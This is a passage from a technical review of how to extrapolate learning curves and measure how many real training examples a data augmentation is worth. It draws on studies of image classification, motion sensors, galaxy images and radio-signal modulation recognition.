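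Hestness and colleagues found that badly chosen settings can keep a network at the level of guessing even when it has enough data to learn. If the smallest subsets score close to chance, a team should first try other settings, then leave any points that stay near chance out of a plain power-law fit.

### Ranges and probabilities

*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) predicts a range of likely accuracies, whereas a single fitted curve gives one value however weak the evidence. It uses a Gaussian process, which treats the true learning curve as uncertain, and centres its predictions on a power law. The range widens for dataset sizes further from those measured. Users can also set a maximum score, such as 95% when doctors disagree about some of the images.

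Harvey and colleagues trained classifiers on 60 to 360 medical images and predicted how they would score if trained on up to 20,000. On the two largest datasets, which covered seven diagnostic or labelling tasks, they tested whether the 95% range of each prediction contained the score that models trained on more images reached. With 5,000 images, it did so at least 98% of the time on every task. With 20,000, it did so 100% of the time on six tasks, which suggests that the ranges were a little too wide. On the seventh, finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the range contained the true score only 49% of the time, so predictions for 55 times the largest measured training size can fail even when the method accounts for uncertainty.

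A team also needs to choose how likely it wants to be to reach its performance target. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sample sizes that teams tend to confuse, the number of patients a model needs to reach the target on average across datasets of that size, and the number it needs to reach the target with, say, 80% probability. A team that plans for the average has roughly an even chance of falling short, because it will collect only one dataset. Models whose results vary a lot with small changes in their data, such as deep networks, need a larger margin. A team can estimate that margin from how much performance varies across its repeated subsets.

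### When more data makes a model worse

All of these methods assume that more data helps. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases where it doesn't, even after averaging over many datasets. Peaking and dipping are two of the three main types it covers.

In peaking, which deep learning researchers call double descent, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the training set grows. The peak tends to occur where the number of examples matches the model's capacity, which is where the model is least stable. A team that tested only subset sizes where the error is rising would conclude that more data is harmful, even though collecting enough to pass the peak would reduce the error again.

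In dipping, the error falls and then rises permanently, so the best model comes from a limited amount of data. Dipping requires that the best possible rule lie outside what the model can represent, and that training optimise something other than the score the team reports. The second condition is common, since networks usually train on a loss while people report accuracy. Many of the clearest examples involve simple classifiers and artificial problems, which makes dipping a less likely explanation for a strange curve from a large network. However, Loog and Viering report that curves often dip when an algorithm picks the examples to label.

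A rise in test error between two training set sizes matters only if it is larger than the spread between runs. If it is, fitting a power law through it makes no sense. Training at more sizes around the rise, and with a larger or smaller network, should show whether the rise moves with the network's capacity, as a double descent peak would.

Curves for different methods can also cross. In one comparison that Viering and Loog describe, the curves for a simple and a more complex classifier crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and the simple one was usually ahead when data was scarce. A ranking of methods at 500 examples may not hold at 50,000, so a team should extrapolate with the kind of model it expects to use.

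### Motion sensors in 2026

Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, applied the procedure to inertial sensors, the parts of a phone or watch that measure movement, using six public datasets with 102.75 hours of recordings from 142 people. The networks recognised either an activity, such as walking, or where someone was carrying a phone. For each dataset, they trained networks on ten amounts of data, from 35,000 to 350,000 samples for the full set of classes and from 10,000 to 100,000 for a simplified two-class version. They fitted accuracy = a·log(n) + b to the results for the two smallest sizes, then the three smallest and so on, and compared each curve with the one fitted to all ten.

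Four of the six full tasks came within 5% of the final curve after about four sizes, and one was within 0.5% after two. The other two tasks needed seven of the ten sizes to come within 5%. Their curves from the first two sizes differed from the final ones by an average of 30% on PAMAP2, which has 18 activities, and 43% on a phone-position dataset. A small pilot study would have been enough for most of these tasks, but a team could not have told from the first two measurements whether theirs was one of them.

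The logarithm is part of the problem because it has no upper limit. At 350,000 samples, the first PAMAP2 curve predicts an accuracy of 127%, while the final curve predicts 87%. Kruzel and Klein report that power laws fitted these datasets worse, but Viering and Loog consider a logarithm suspect for any score with an upper limit. It may fit the measured range well and still be wrong beyond it. The comparison also measures only agreement between fitted curves, which doesn't show that a curve correctly predicts accuracy on a larger dataset.

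The sample counts are also hard to interpret. Kruzel and Klein describe them as one-second windows that overlap by half, but the smallest dataset has 1.8 hours of recordings, enough for only about 13,000 such windows. The counts may refer to individual sensor readings. Kruzel and Klein also describe cutting the recordings into windows before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test window could share half its readings with a training window. That would make the curves higher and flatter than they would be for new wearers.

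## Measuring how many real examples an augmentation is worth

Once a team has a learning curve for its unaugmented model, it can find the point where that model does as well as an augmented one. The exchange rate is the number of real examples at that point divided by the number the augmented model used. If a model trained on 1,000 photographs with augmentation does as well as one trained on 1,650 without it, the exchange rate is 1.65 and the augmentation is worth 650 extra photographs. A rate of 1 means the augmentation makes no difference, and a rate below 1 means it makes the model worse.

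### Deriving the rate from two curves

Suppose that a power law describes each kind of model, and that the two curves share the exponent c and the error floor b:

error without augmentation = a_ref·n^(-c) + b

error with augmentation = a_aug·n^(-c) + b

Let m be the number of real examples an unaugmented model needs to match an augmented model trained on n. At that point the two errors are equal, so a_ref·m^(-c) + b = a_aug·n^(-c) + b. The floors cancel, and rearranging gives

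exchange rate = m/n = (a_ref/a_aug)^(1/c)

The dataset size n has dropped out, so the rate is the same for 500 examples as for 500,000. But it depends strongly on the exponent c. Suppose an augmentation removes a fifth of the error above the floor, so that a_ref/a_aug is 1.25. The rate is then 1.6 if c is 0.5, 2.1 if c is 0.3, and 5.6 if c is 0.13, the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured for translation. When more real data lowers the error only slowly, even a modest gain from augmentation is worth many real examples. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the augmentation is good or that more real data hardly helps.

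The two curves may not share a floor. Augmented copies differ slightly from real examples, so a model trained on them can end up with a small error that it would not otherwise have. As an invented example, let the error in percent be 400/√n + 5 without augmentation and 280/√n + 6 with it. If the floors were equal, the rate would be 2.04 at every size. With the higher floor, it falls:

| Real examples, n | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation | Real examples needed to match, m | Exchange rate | Extra examples, m − n |
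|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0% | 34.0% | 190 | 1.90 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 17.6% | 14.9% | 1,650 | 1.65 | 650 |
| 5,000 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 6,500 | 1.30 | 1,500 |
| 14,400 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 14,400 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 45,000 | 0.45 | −55,000 |

The rate falls steadily, but the number of extra examples rises at first because the base set grows faster than the rate shrinks. The number peaks at about 1,500 and returns to zero when the base set reaches 14,400 examples. The augmented model's error can never get below 6%, which the model reaches without augmentation on 160,000 real examples, so no augmented dataset is worth more than 160,000 real examples.

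A lower exponent for the augmented model has a similar effect. If the floors are equal but the exponents differ, the rate is proportional to n^(c_aug/c_ref − 1). With exponents of 0.25 for the augmented model and 0.3 for the unaugmented one, the rate falls by about a third with every tenfold increase in data.

If the augmented model instead has the lower error floor, the exchange rate grows with dataset size. Once the augmented model's error drops below the unaugmented model's floor, no exchange rate exists, because the unaugmented model could not reach that error with any amount of further data of the same kind.

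### The CINIC-10 experiments

Measuring a rate without extrapolating requires far more real data than the base set contains, and few small-image datasets are large enough. Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, a larger substitute for CIFAR-10 with small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed exact duplicates and every image that also appears in CIFAR-10, then set aside 10,000 images for measuring accuracy, which left 193,523 for training. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, without augmentation on 13 dataset sizes from 1,000 to 192,000, always for 60,000 steps. They measured each augmentation against the curve from these reference models.

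Training on 50,000 photographs with TrivialAugment matched training on about 150,000 without augmentation, a rate of about 3. This policy, which included random crops and mirroring, had the highest peak benefit of those plotted, but its benefit also faded fastest as the base set grew. Mirroring alone was worth much less at 50,000 photographs, but on the fitted curves it kept helping up to about 350,000, an extrapolation beyond the largest training run of 192,000.

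Geiping and colleagues explain the difference through consistency, meaning how closely the copies resemble real examples, and diversity, meaning how much variety they add. A mirrored photograph of a ship could pass for a real one, but there is only one mirror image. TrivialAugment can produce many versions of the ship, some in colours or at angles that no photograph in the collection has. The added variety helps more than the distortion hurts when real photographs are scarce. When they are plentiful, the network needs less variety but still learns things from the distorted copies that are not true of the test pictures.

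An earlier workshop version of the study, *How much Data is Augmentation Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), describes the gains as transient. The number of extra examples each augmentation is worth rises to a peak, then declines until the fitted curves predict that the augmentation hurts performance. The invented table above shows the same pattern, which a higher floor would produce.

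### How much each extra copy adds

To find out whether an augmented photograph can replace a new one, Geiping and colleagues also stored a fixed number of randomly augmented copies of each of 48,000 photographs and trained only on those copies. The table gives the exchange rate for each set. It also gives the value of each added copy as a fraction of a new real photograph, calculated from the differences between the rates. A dagger marks rates they extrapolated.

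| Copies of each photograph | Rate, crops and mirroring | Value of each added copy | Rate, TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring | Value of each added copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 3.72 | 0.20 | 2.86 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 4.00† | – | 3.71 | 0.11 |
| Fresh copies throughout | 3.79 | – | 4.00† | – |

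The first two cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph were almost as useful as new photographs. Replacing every original with one copy made almost no difference, and a second copy was worth 0.94 of a new photograph. The third and fourth copies were worth about half a photograph each, and the fifth to eighth about a fifth each. Together, the eight copies were worth 3.72 real photographs.

TrivialAugment copies were worth less than cropped and mirrored copies at first but kept adding value for longer, and the fifth to eighth were worth slightly more than their cropped and mirrored counterparts. This is why the policy looks poor in a test with one copy per photograph but very good when training makes fresh copies throughout.

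With mirroring alone, the rate has a clear limit because a photograph has only two versions. The rate stayed between 1.79 and 1.88 whether the training set held four random copies of each photograph, 32 or an unlimited number. A set with both the original and mirrored versions of every photograph reached 1.89, so a mirror image was worth 0.89 of a new photograph.

The value of a copy also depends on what else is in the training set. A network trained only on upside-down photographs did as well on ordinary test photographs as one trained on about 2,400 normal photographs, a rate of 0.05. Training on the originals and the upside-down copies together gave a rate of 1.30, so each copy was worth 0.3 of a new photograph.

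Some popular transformations were harmful. With fresh copies, the rate was 0.93 for random changes of colour and contrast (colour jitter) and 0.76 for blurring, so 48,000 photographs with blurring did no better than about 36,500 without it. Much of TrivialAugment's high rate comes from the simpler transformations used with it. Its rate was 2.12 without crops and mirroring, while crops and mirroring without TrivialAugment had a rate of 3.79.

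### Rates at the edge of the measurements

The largest reference model used 192,000 photographs, four times the base set of 48,000, so a rate of 4.00 in the table is best read as "about four or more". Fitted curves also give different rates from interpolation. For TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring, the curves give a rate of 3 at 50,000 photographs, while the table gives at least 4 at 48,000. Large exchange rates are uncertain by a third or more, even in a careful study.

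The problem is worse when the reference curve is nearly flat. Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST, where networks of this type classify more than 99% of the digits correctly and the reference data stopped at 60,000 images. TrivialAugment without crops or mirroring had a rate of 4.38 with two stored copies per digit, 1.12 with four and no rate with 32. At that accuracy, a difference of a few test digits is enough to change a modest rate into an infinite one.

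Some published rates are extrapolated well beyond the measured range. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026), a study of networks that detect facial movements, reports that matching the benefit of its generated faces would take about five times as much labelled real data. The estimate extends a power law fitted to subsets of the real dataset, and no one has trained a model on that much real data. Lucas and colleagues' collection tests showed how inaccurate such extrapolations can be.

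The choice of curve affects the individual numbers more than the general pattern. Geiping and colleagues refitted their results with several other formulas, including one that cannot exceed 100% accuracy. The ranking of augmentations and the way their benefits rose and fell stayed broadly the same, though one formula changed the value of perspective distortions, which tilt a picture as if the camera had moved.

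The training length probably makes the strongest augmentations look slightly worse than they are. *Ctrl-A* reports that strongly augmented networks on CIFAR-10 kept improving with longer training across the whole range it tested, up to 500 epochs. When Geiping and colleagues trained for 640 epochs instead of 160, AutoAugment's rate rose from 1.63 to 1.77 and blurring's fell from 0.76 to 0.69. They also used the same settings for every model, which probably favours augmentation, so the two biases may partly cancel.

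### Tests on different kinds of pictures

All of these rates were measured on test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. Geiping and colleagues also tested the CINIC-10 networks on two other sets. CIFAR-10 has the same ten classes, but its makers processed the images slightly differently. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other common defects. The table shows exchange rates for 48,000 photographs with fresh copies. A dagger again marks extrapolated rates.

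| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Blurring | 0.76 | 1.40 | No rate |
| Perspective distortions | 2.50 | 4.34† | No rate |
| AugMix with crops and mirroring | 3.74 | 9.01† | No rate |
| TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring | 4.00† | 7.60† | No rate |

AugMix blends several altered versions of a picture into one. "No rate" means that the augmented network scored higher than the unaugmented curve would reach with any amount of CINIC-10 data. For TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring, this was already true above about 3,000 photographs. Mirroring and crops, however, made the network worse on damaged pictures than no augmentation did. Geiping and colleagues do not explain why.

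The effect of blurring depended heavily on the target conditions. It was harmful on clean pictures from the same collection, useful on the slightly different CIFAR-10 pictures and better than any amount of extra data on the damaged ones. The damaged set includes blurred pictures, so training on blur prepared the networks for part of the test. The extra real data was more clean photographs, so the experiment did not measure how blurring compares with collecting real blurred pictures, which a team that expects blur in use could do.

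The missing rates are informative, but the very high ones mean little, because the unaugmented curve on corrupted images is so flat that small differences in accuracy produce almost any rate. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, colour jitter had a rate of 17 with one stored copy, 191 with two, none with four and 3 with 32.

Replacing each photograph with a single TrivialAugment copy lowered accuracy on CINIC-10's own test pictures. The same replacement raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a slightly different dataset, once the base set had more than about 75,000 photographs. Few teams can be sure that their training data matches the conditions of use more closely than these two datasets match each other, so a rate measured on held-out training data may understate the benefit of varied augmentation.

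### Other networks and datasets

Larger networks gained more. Geiping and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18, the number of features it computes at each layer, and the value of TrivialAugment rose reliably with it. Wider networks have more capacity to overfit a small training set and more capacity to learn from varied copies. They also tested different designs. These are the rates for eight stored copies of each of 48,000 CINIC-10 photographs, with each network measured against its own unaugmented curve:

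| Network | Crops and mirroring | TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | 3.72 | 2.86 |
| ResNet-8, 78,000 parameters | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| VGG-11, an older convolutional network | 2.99 | 2.46 |
| ConvMixer, a newer design, 1.3 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.21 |

A team should therefore not use a rate measured on a different kind of network. ConvMixer gained less than half as much from crops and mirroring as ResNet-18 did, and for ConvMixer a set with two cropped copies of each photograph was worth slightly less than the original set (0.93). Geiping and colleagues' fitted curves nevertheless show a large benefit from TrivialAugment for ConvMixer and little for the Swin Transformer, which has more features built specifically for images. Swin's low rate may partly reflect poor training, since it reached only 78% on CIFAR-10 with the same training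 settings that took ResNet-18 to 95%.

The rate also depends on the dataset. Eight stored copies with crops and mirroring had a rate of 2.30 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.72 on CINIC-10. The CIFAR-100 figure is an extrapolation because the reference models stopped at 50,000 images. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, random mirroring had a rate of 0.16. Training on 48,000 letters with mirroring worked about as well as training on 7,700 without it, presumably because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

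The appendix adds a check on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a larger network. The models were trained for about 100 epochs with no augmentation, with random crops and mirroring, or with those plus TrivialAugment. Power laws again fitted the accuracies closely. Geiping and colleagues say that ImageNet is not ideal for this purpose, because it is small for its complexity and they had no larger matching dataset for the reference models. The check is stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for any particular exchange rate.

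### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, provide a useful independent check, although their main subject is generated images. They trained four kinds of network on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of several datasets, with and without one stored, randomly altered copy of each image. With 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 reached 84.20% without the copies and 87.25% with them, while 18,000 real photographs gave 90.24%. The copies therefore brought about half the gain of doubling the real data. Interpolating between the accuracies at the different sizes gives the value of each copy as a fraction of a new photograph:

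| Real photographs | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer | Swin Transformer | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 18,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 27,000 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 36,000 | 0.11 | Over 0.25 | 0.25 | Over 0.25 |

For ResNet-18, the most accurate of the four models, an augmented copy lost most of its value as the base set grew. The decline was weaker for ConvNeXt-V2 and hard to see for the two transformers, which were much less accurate and had more left to learn. With a base set of 36,000 photographs, the method cannot measure values above 0.25, because the training set has only 45,000.

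These values are lower than Geiping and colleagues' 0.94 for a second copy, mainly because all of Kua and Song's networks trained with fresh random augmentation, even those without stored copies. Their result therefore measures how much another, stronger set of copies adds to a recipe that already has augmentation, as most teams' recipes do. Kua and Song also fixed the number of epochs, which favours the copies, because the network with 9,000 photographs and 9,000 copies trained for a third more steps than a network with the 13,500 real photographs that would match it.

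Butterworth and Spindler (2026) found the same decline on a much larger dataset of 230,000 galaxy images labelled by volunteers, in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*. Augmentation generally helped their network classify galaxy shapes, but by much less as the training set grew. Using some sensible transformations mattered more than which ones they chose. They also found that a network of a given size reaches a saturation point, like the plateau of Hestness and colleagues' small speech recogniser, beyond which augmentation could not improve it. This fits the finding that wider networks gain more.

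There is less evidence outside classification. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) trained a network to outline structures in retinal images, adding real images to the training set and then mirrored copies, with 30 training runs at each set size. The mirrored copies improved the score considerably, and the gains were beginning to level off by the time all the copies had been added.

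*Equally Critical* (2025) suggests that augmentation does not always help most when data is scarce. Under one of the training strategies it compared, only random cropping with resizing helped when there were few images per class, and MixUp and CutMix, which blend pairs of images, gave slight gains only above 16,000 images per class. Under another strategy, every augmentation helped at every size. The training recipe can change which augmentations help, which is another reason to measure a rate with the recipe a team will use.

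When a transformation is an exact symmetry of the problem, copies can replace new examples for much longer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, studied networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, so a rotated copy is as correct as the original. They first trained networks on 34 million examples, using each once. Networks trained for tens of epochs on 1% of those examples followed the same power law, though networks without built-in rotational symmetry did so only with augmentation. That 1% is still about 340,000 examples, so the result may not carry over to a dataset of a few hundred.

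In the same study, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found better exponents for networks with more symmetry built in, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found the same exponent for every network design they tried. Averaging a network's predictions over several augmented copies of each input lowered the whole curve but did not change its exponent. An augmentation that acts this way would have a constant exchange rate.

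### Estimating a rate from a small dataset

A team does not need 192,000 photographs to use this method, because it can measure the rate on subsets of its own data and follow the trend. Suppose it has 2,000 photographs:

1. Take the unaugmented learning curve, measured at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 photographs.
2. Train augmented models on the three smaller subsets, with their own search for settings and the same number of steps.
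3. For each augmented model, find the point on the unaugmented curve with the same score, interpolating between measured sizes.
4. Divide by the number of photographs the augmented model used, and see how the rate changes from one size to the next.

If the models followed the invented curves from the start of this section, the team would measure rates of 1.83, 1.75 and 1.65. Extending that trend by one more doubling suggests a rate slightly above 1.5 for the full dataset, where the true figure would be 1.52. The team extrapolates only this last rate and measures the others from models it has trained.

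Repeating the calculation for each random subset shows how uncertain the rate is, which matters most where the curve is flat. In Kua and Song's results for ResNet-18 with 36,000 photographs, an error of 0.2 points in accuracy would change the estimated value of each copy by about 0.05, almost half the 0.11 in the table. If the augmented model beats the unaugmented one trained on all 2,000 photographs, the team should report that the rate is above the measurable limit rather than extend the curve to estimate it.

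### Scoring individual copies

An exchange rate describes a whole augmented dataset, including any harmful copies. Data Shapley, a method adapted from game theory, scores each training example individually. In principle, it involves adding the examples to an empty set one at a time, in every possible order, and retraining the model after each addition. An example's score is the average change in test accuracy from adding it, across all orders.

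The exact calculation is impractical for a real dataset. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of examples. Twenty examples have more than a million subsets. The usual shortcut is to randomly sample some of the orders in which examples can be added, and to count an example's contribution as zero once the set is so large that adding more hardly changes the score.

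The method can also give an augmented copy nearly as much credit as its original, although the team could not have made the copy without the original. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 50% by guessing, 70% after training on an original photograph, 69% after training on only its mirrored copy, and 73% after training on both. The original adds 20 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, averaging 12. The copy adds 19 or 3, averaging 11. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, prove that duplicating a dataset transfers half of its value to the duplicates, under standard assumptions about training.

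Their alternative always adds the originals before the copies. In the example, the original scores 20 and the copy 3, and in general the copies' scores add up to the total gain from augmentation. They tested the method on handwritten digits with rotated, rescaled and shifted copies, on a table of census records and on handwritten characters. Removing the highest-scoring copies from the training set hurt accuracy more than removing those that other scoring methods ranked highest, and removing the lowest-scoring copies helped most. The scores can also help in choosing augmentation settings. For the digit 0, the most useful copies tended to be rotated anticlockwise, and for the digit 1 they tended to be smaller than the original.

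The scores are in points of accuracy and do not convert directly into a number of real examples. They are also hard to compute for deep networks. Zheng and colleagues used simple classifiers for all three tests, mostly one that labels a picture by a vote among the five most similar training pictures. They also offer a faster version that avoids retraining by using this kind of classifier in place of the team's own model. A copy that helps a nearest-neighbour vote may not help a deep network equally, so a team that drops low-scoring copies should retrain its own network and check that the test score improves.

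## Testing augmentation against a longer data capture: radio signals

Researchers estimated how many extra photographs augmentation can replace by holding back part of existing datasets. A team that records radio signals can choose directly between making altered copies and leaving its receivers running to collect more data. Clark and colleagues examined that choice in a 2020 study, measuring the value of altered copies both per stored example and per captured recording.

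### The task and the recordings

Their networks had to recognise a signal's modulation. The simplest scheme in the study, BPSK, switches a radio wave between two phases, and QPSK uses four. QAM16 and QAM64 combine changes of phase and strength into 16 or 64 states, which lie so close together that noise easily makes one look like another. The easiest problem had three classes: BPSK, QPSK and plain noise. The second added the two QAM schemes to make five, and the third added three schemes that vary the frequency and two analogue ones, AM and FM, to make ten.

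Two weatherproof radios exchanged these signals for four months at a Virginia Tech farm in 2018. *Training from Zero* (Clark and Michaels, 2024) describes the same capture but dates it to 2019. The radios stood about 110 metres apart with a clear line of sight, then about a kilometre apart with natural obstacles in between. Each example is a run of 1,024 samples, separated from the next by a gap of the same length. After filtering, about 2.15 million examples per class remained for training and 239,000 for testing.

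Before a network can classify a signal, a receiver has to find it and cut it out of the surrounding spectrum. The receiver may misjudge the signal's centre frequency (frequency offset) or sample faster than the signal requires, which makes the signal look stretched. Clark and colleagues altered these two things and the amount of noise in their copies, because all three take little computation. They made matched copies, with alterations that followed the distortions measured in the recordings, and assumed copies, with alterations that followed ranges an expert might have guessed beforehand.

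| Distortion | Measured in the recordings | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength relative to noise | −10 to 80 dB, mostly below 20 | 0 to 20 dB, evenly spread |
| Frequency offset, as a share of the sampling rate | Up to 20% either way, mostly within 5% | Up to 10% either way, evenly spread |
| Sampling rate, as a multiple of the minimum needed | 2 to 32, about two thirds between 2 and 8 | 2 to 8, evenly spread |

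A signal is a hundred times as strong as the noise at 20 dB and a tenth as strong at −10 dB. The matched copies also preserved the relationships between the three distortions within each modulation, while in the assumed copies each distortion was drawn independently. Augmentation could add noise but not remove it, so when a draw called for a cleaner signal than the recording, the noise stayed as it was.

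For each captured example, the team stored ten copies of each type. It also built two sets of simulated signals, one with the measured distortions and one with the assumed ones. It trained the same network design on many different amounts of each kind of data and tested every network on the held-out field recordings.

### Counting stored examples

Per stored example, captured data generally beat matched copies, which beat assumed ones. Clark and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, the log-logistic, to each group:

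accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−p·(log₁₀ n − q)))

Here n is the number of stored examples per class, and p and q are fitted numbers. For ten classes, captured data gave p = 0.627 and q = 3.573, so 100,000 captured examples per class reach an accuracy of 71%. The curve for the matched set reaches 71% at about 272,000 stored examples. An average stored example in the matched set, which mixes originals and copies, was therefore worth 0.37 of a captured one. The same calculation at other accuracies gives this table:

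| Accuracy at which the curves are compared | 3 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level that 100,000 captured examples per class reach | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Level that 1 million captured examples per class reach | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The first two rows fall within the range of the captured data. The last row comes from Clark and colleagues' forecasts for 95% accuracy and is far outside that range. They estimate that captured data alone would need 6.7 million examples per class for three classes, 560 million for five and 184.5 million for ten. These are 3, 260 and 86 times the 2.15 million they had.

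A value of 1.7 would mean that an altered copy improves a network more than a new recording from the field, which is hard to believe. It arises because the fitted curve for the matched set is slightly steeper than the curve for captured data in all three problems, so it must eventually overtake the other if both are extended far enough. For five classes, they cross at about 107 million examples per class, and nobody has trained a network on that many. Kua and Song found the opposite trend in photographs, where a copy usually lost value as the base set grew.

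The assumed copies did worse on the same forecasts, with each copy worth 0.60, 0.18 and 0.30 of a captured example. They also lowered accuracy on a simulated test set whose distortions came from the same assumed ranges. Clark and colleagues did not expect this, and concluded that what happens to a signal between transmitter and receiver matters more than the receiver's errors in finding it.

Their results with simulated signals support that explanation. The simulated signals contained the same three distortions but none of the real path's reflections, obstacles or hardware flaws. Networks trained on them easily learned to classify simulated signals, but in the field their accuracy was generally no more than twice that of guessing. For ten classes, a tenfold increase in simulated data added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Using the measured distortions in the simulation raised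 average field accuracy by a relative 5% with three classes and 8% with five, but lowered it by 5% with ten.

### Counting captured examples

The ranking changes when the number of captured recordings is fixed, as it is for a team that has finished capturing data. With ten classes, the fitted curve for matched copies lay above the curve for captured data alone at every size. With three and five classes, the advantage of matched copies grew with the amount of captured data.

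The two results are compatible. If a stored example in the matched set is worth 0.37 of a captured one, a recording with two copies gives three stored examples worth about 1.1 recordings, slightly more than the recording alone. This calculation is rough because Clark and colleagues pooled networks trained with one to ten copies per recording and did not plot the number of copies. Their charts therefore don't show how much a stored example is worth at a particular augmentation factor.

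Adding augmented copies based on assumptions usually gave worse results than training on captured data alone, as long as there was enough captured data for a network to learn from. With ten classes, adding the copies beat captured data alone only at about 72,000 recordings per class, and by about 1.5 points.

The comparison cannot show which difference between the two kinds of copy was responsible. The assumed ranges left out the extremes, spread the distortions too evenly and ignored the connections between them. The matched copies also relied on data that a small team would lack. Clark and colleagues describe estimating the distortions from the whole capture database, so a network trained on a thousand recordings per class used a distribution measured on millions. A team could probably estimate three distortions reasonably well from a few hundred recordings, but the study did not test this.

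Copies also helped when captured data was very scarce. Some networks trained only on small captured sets never did much better than guessing, but adding either kind of copy let networks learn from the same number of recordings. Clark and colleagues suggest using this to plan a capture campaign, by making a short trial capture and adding copies to estimate how performance will grow.

Augmentation may have helped small captured sets train partly by giving the network more training steps. The network processed 1,500 examples per step and stopped when its validation loss had not improved for four epochs. The longest run lasted 34 epochs. Clark and colleagues use 101 examples in each of ten classes as an illustration. A set that small fits into one step, so a network could take at most 34 steps. With ten copies of each example, it would take about seven steps per epoch. A small captured set might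 have trained successfully on a longer schedule, but the study did not test this by fixing the number of steps.

Two other choices worked against augmentation. The team mixed recordings and their augmented copies before setting aside a tenth for validation, so copies of one recording could end up in both the training and validation sets, which makes overfitting harder to notice. The team also left failed networks out of the fitted curves. If networks trained only on captured data failed more often at small dataset sizes, as the results suggest, this omission made captured data look better.

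The largest caveat, which applies to every captured example, copied or not, is that the training and test sets came from the same two radios at the same farm over the same months. Clark and colleagues divided individual examples between the sets, so examples recorded a fraction of a second apart could appear in both. The study therefore measured the value of more recordings for a receiver that stays in place. A longer capture of this kind would help less with a new site or transmitter.

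### Forecasts from the same measurements

Clark and colleagues also used a log-linear fit, a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples. For ten classes of captured data, the line and the S-shaped curve both give about 71% accuracy at 100,000 examples per class. At 2.15 million, where the data end, the line gives 91% and the curve 85%, and they diverge quickly beyond that. The table shows how many captured examples per class each fit requires for each target accuracy, and how long continuous transmission would take. The rows for 90% and 99%, and the log-linear entry for 95%, come from putting those targets into the published fits.

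| Target accuracy, 10 classes | Log-linear | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 million, 12 days | 11.9 million, 70 days |
| 95% | 4.3 million, 26 days | 184.5 million, 1,093 days |
| 99% | 8.2 million, 48 days | 79 billion, about 1,300 years |
| 100% | 9.5 million, 56 days | Never |

A team that wanted 95% accuracy could plan for a month or for three years, depending on which curve it fitted to the same points. The log-linear forecasts also imply, implausibly, that the easiest problem would need the most data. Perfect accuracy would take 58.9 million examples per class with three classes, 31.0 million with five and 9.5 million with ten. Networks on the three-class problem were already close to their ceiling, where accuracy rises slowly, so a straight line fitted there reaches 100% only with a very large amount of data.

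Clark and colleagues set the log-logistic curve's ceiling at 100%, though they doubt this network would reach that with any amount of data. When the error is small, the curve behaves like a power law with no error floor and an exponent of p/2.3. For captured data, the exponent is 0.15 with three classes, 0.20 with five and 0.27 with ten, so halving the remaining error would take about 100, 30 and 13 times as much data, respectively. An error floor would raise these requirements, and one seems likely because some recordings in this dataset are so noisy.

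The log-logistic forecast is that the five-class problem needs three times as much data as the ten-class one. One possible reason is that both problems include two QAM schemes that are hard to tell apart in noise. These schemes make up 40% of the examples in the five-class problem and 20% in the ten-class one, so a network that could only guess between them would lose 20 points of accuracy on the first and 10 on the second.

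The table's durations assume that the radios transmit without a break. By the same calculation, the examples the team kept from its more than 20 kinds of signal would fill about a month of transmission, but the capture took four months. A real capture could easily take several times as long as the table predicts.

### The 2022 follow-up

Clark and Michaels (2022) made new fits for the three problems in *Quantifying and Extrapolating Data Needs in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*. With ten classes and a million examples per class, captured data gave 81% accuracy, matched copies 76% and simulated data 20%. Reaching 90% would take 5.25 million captured examples or 7.04 million augmented ones, so an augmented example is worth 0.75 of a captured one. No amount of simulated data would be enough to reach 90%.

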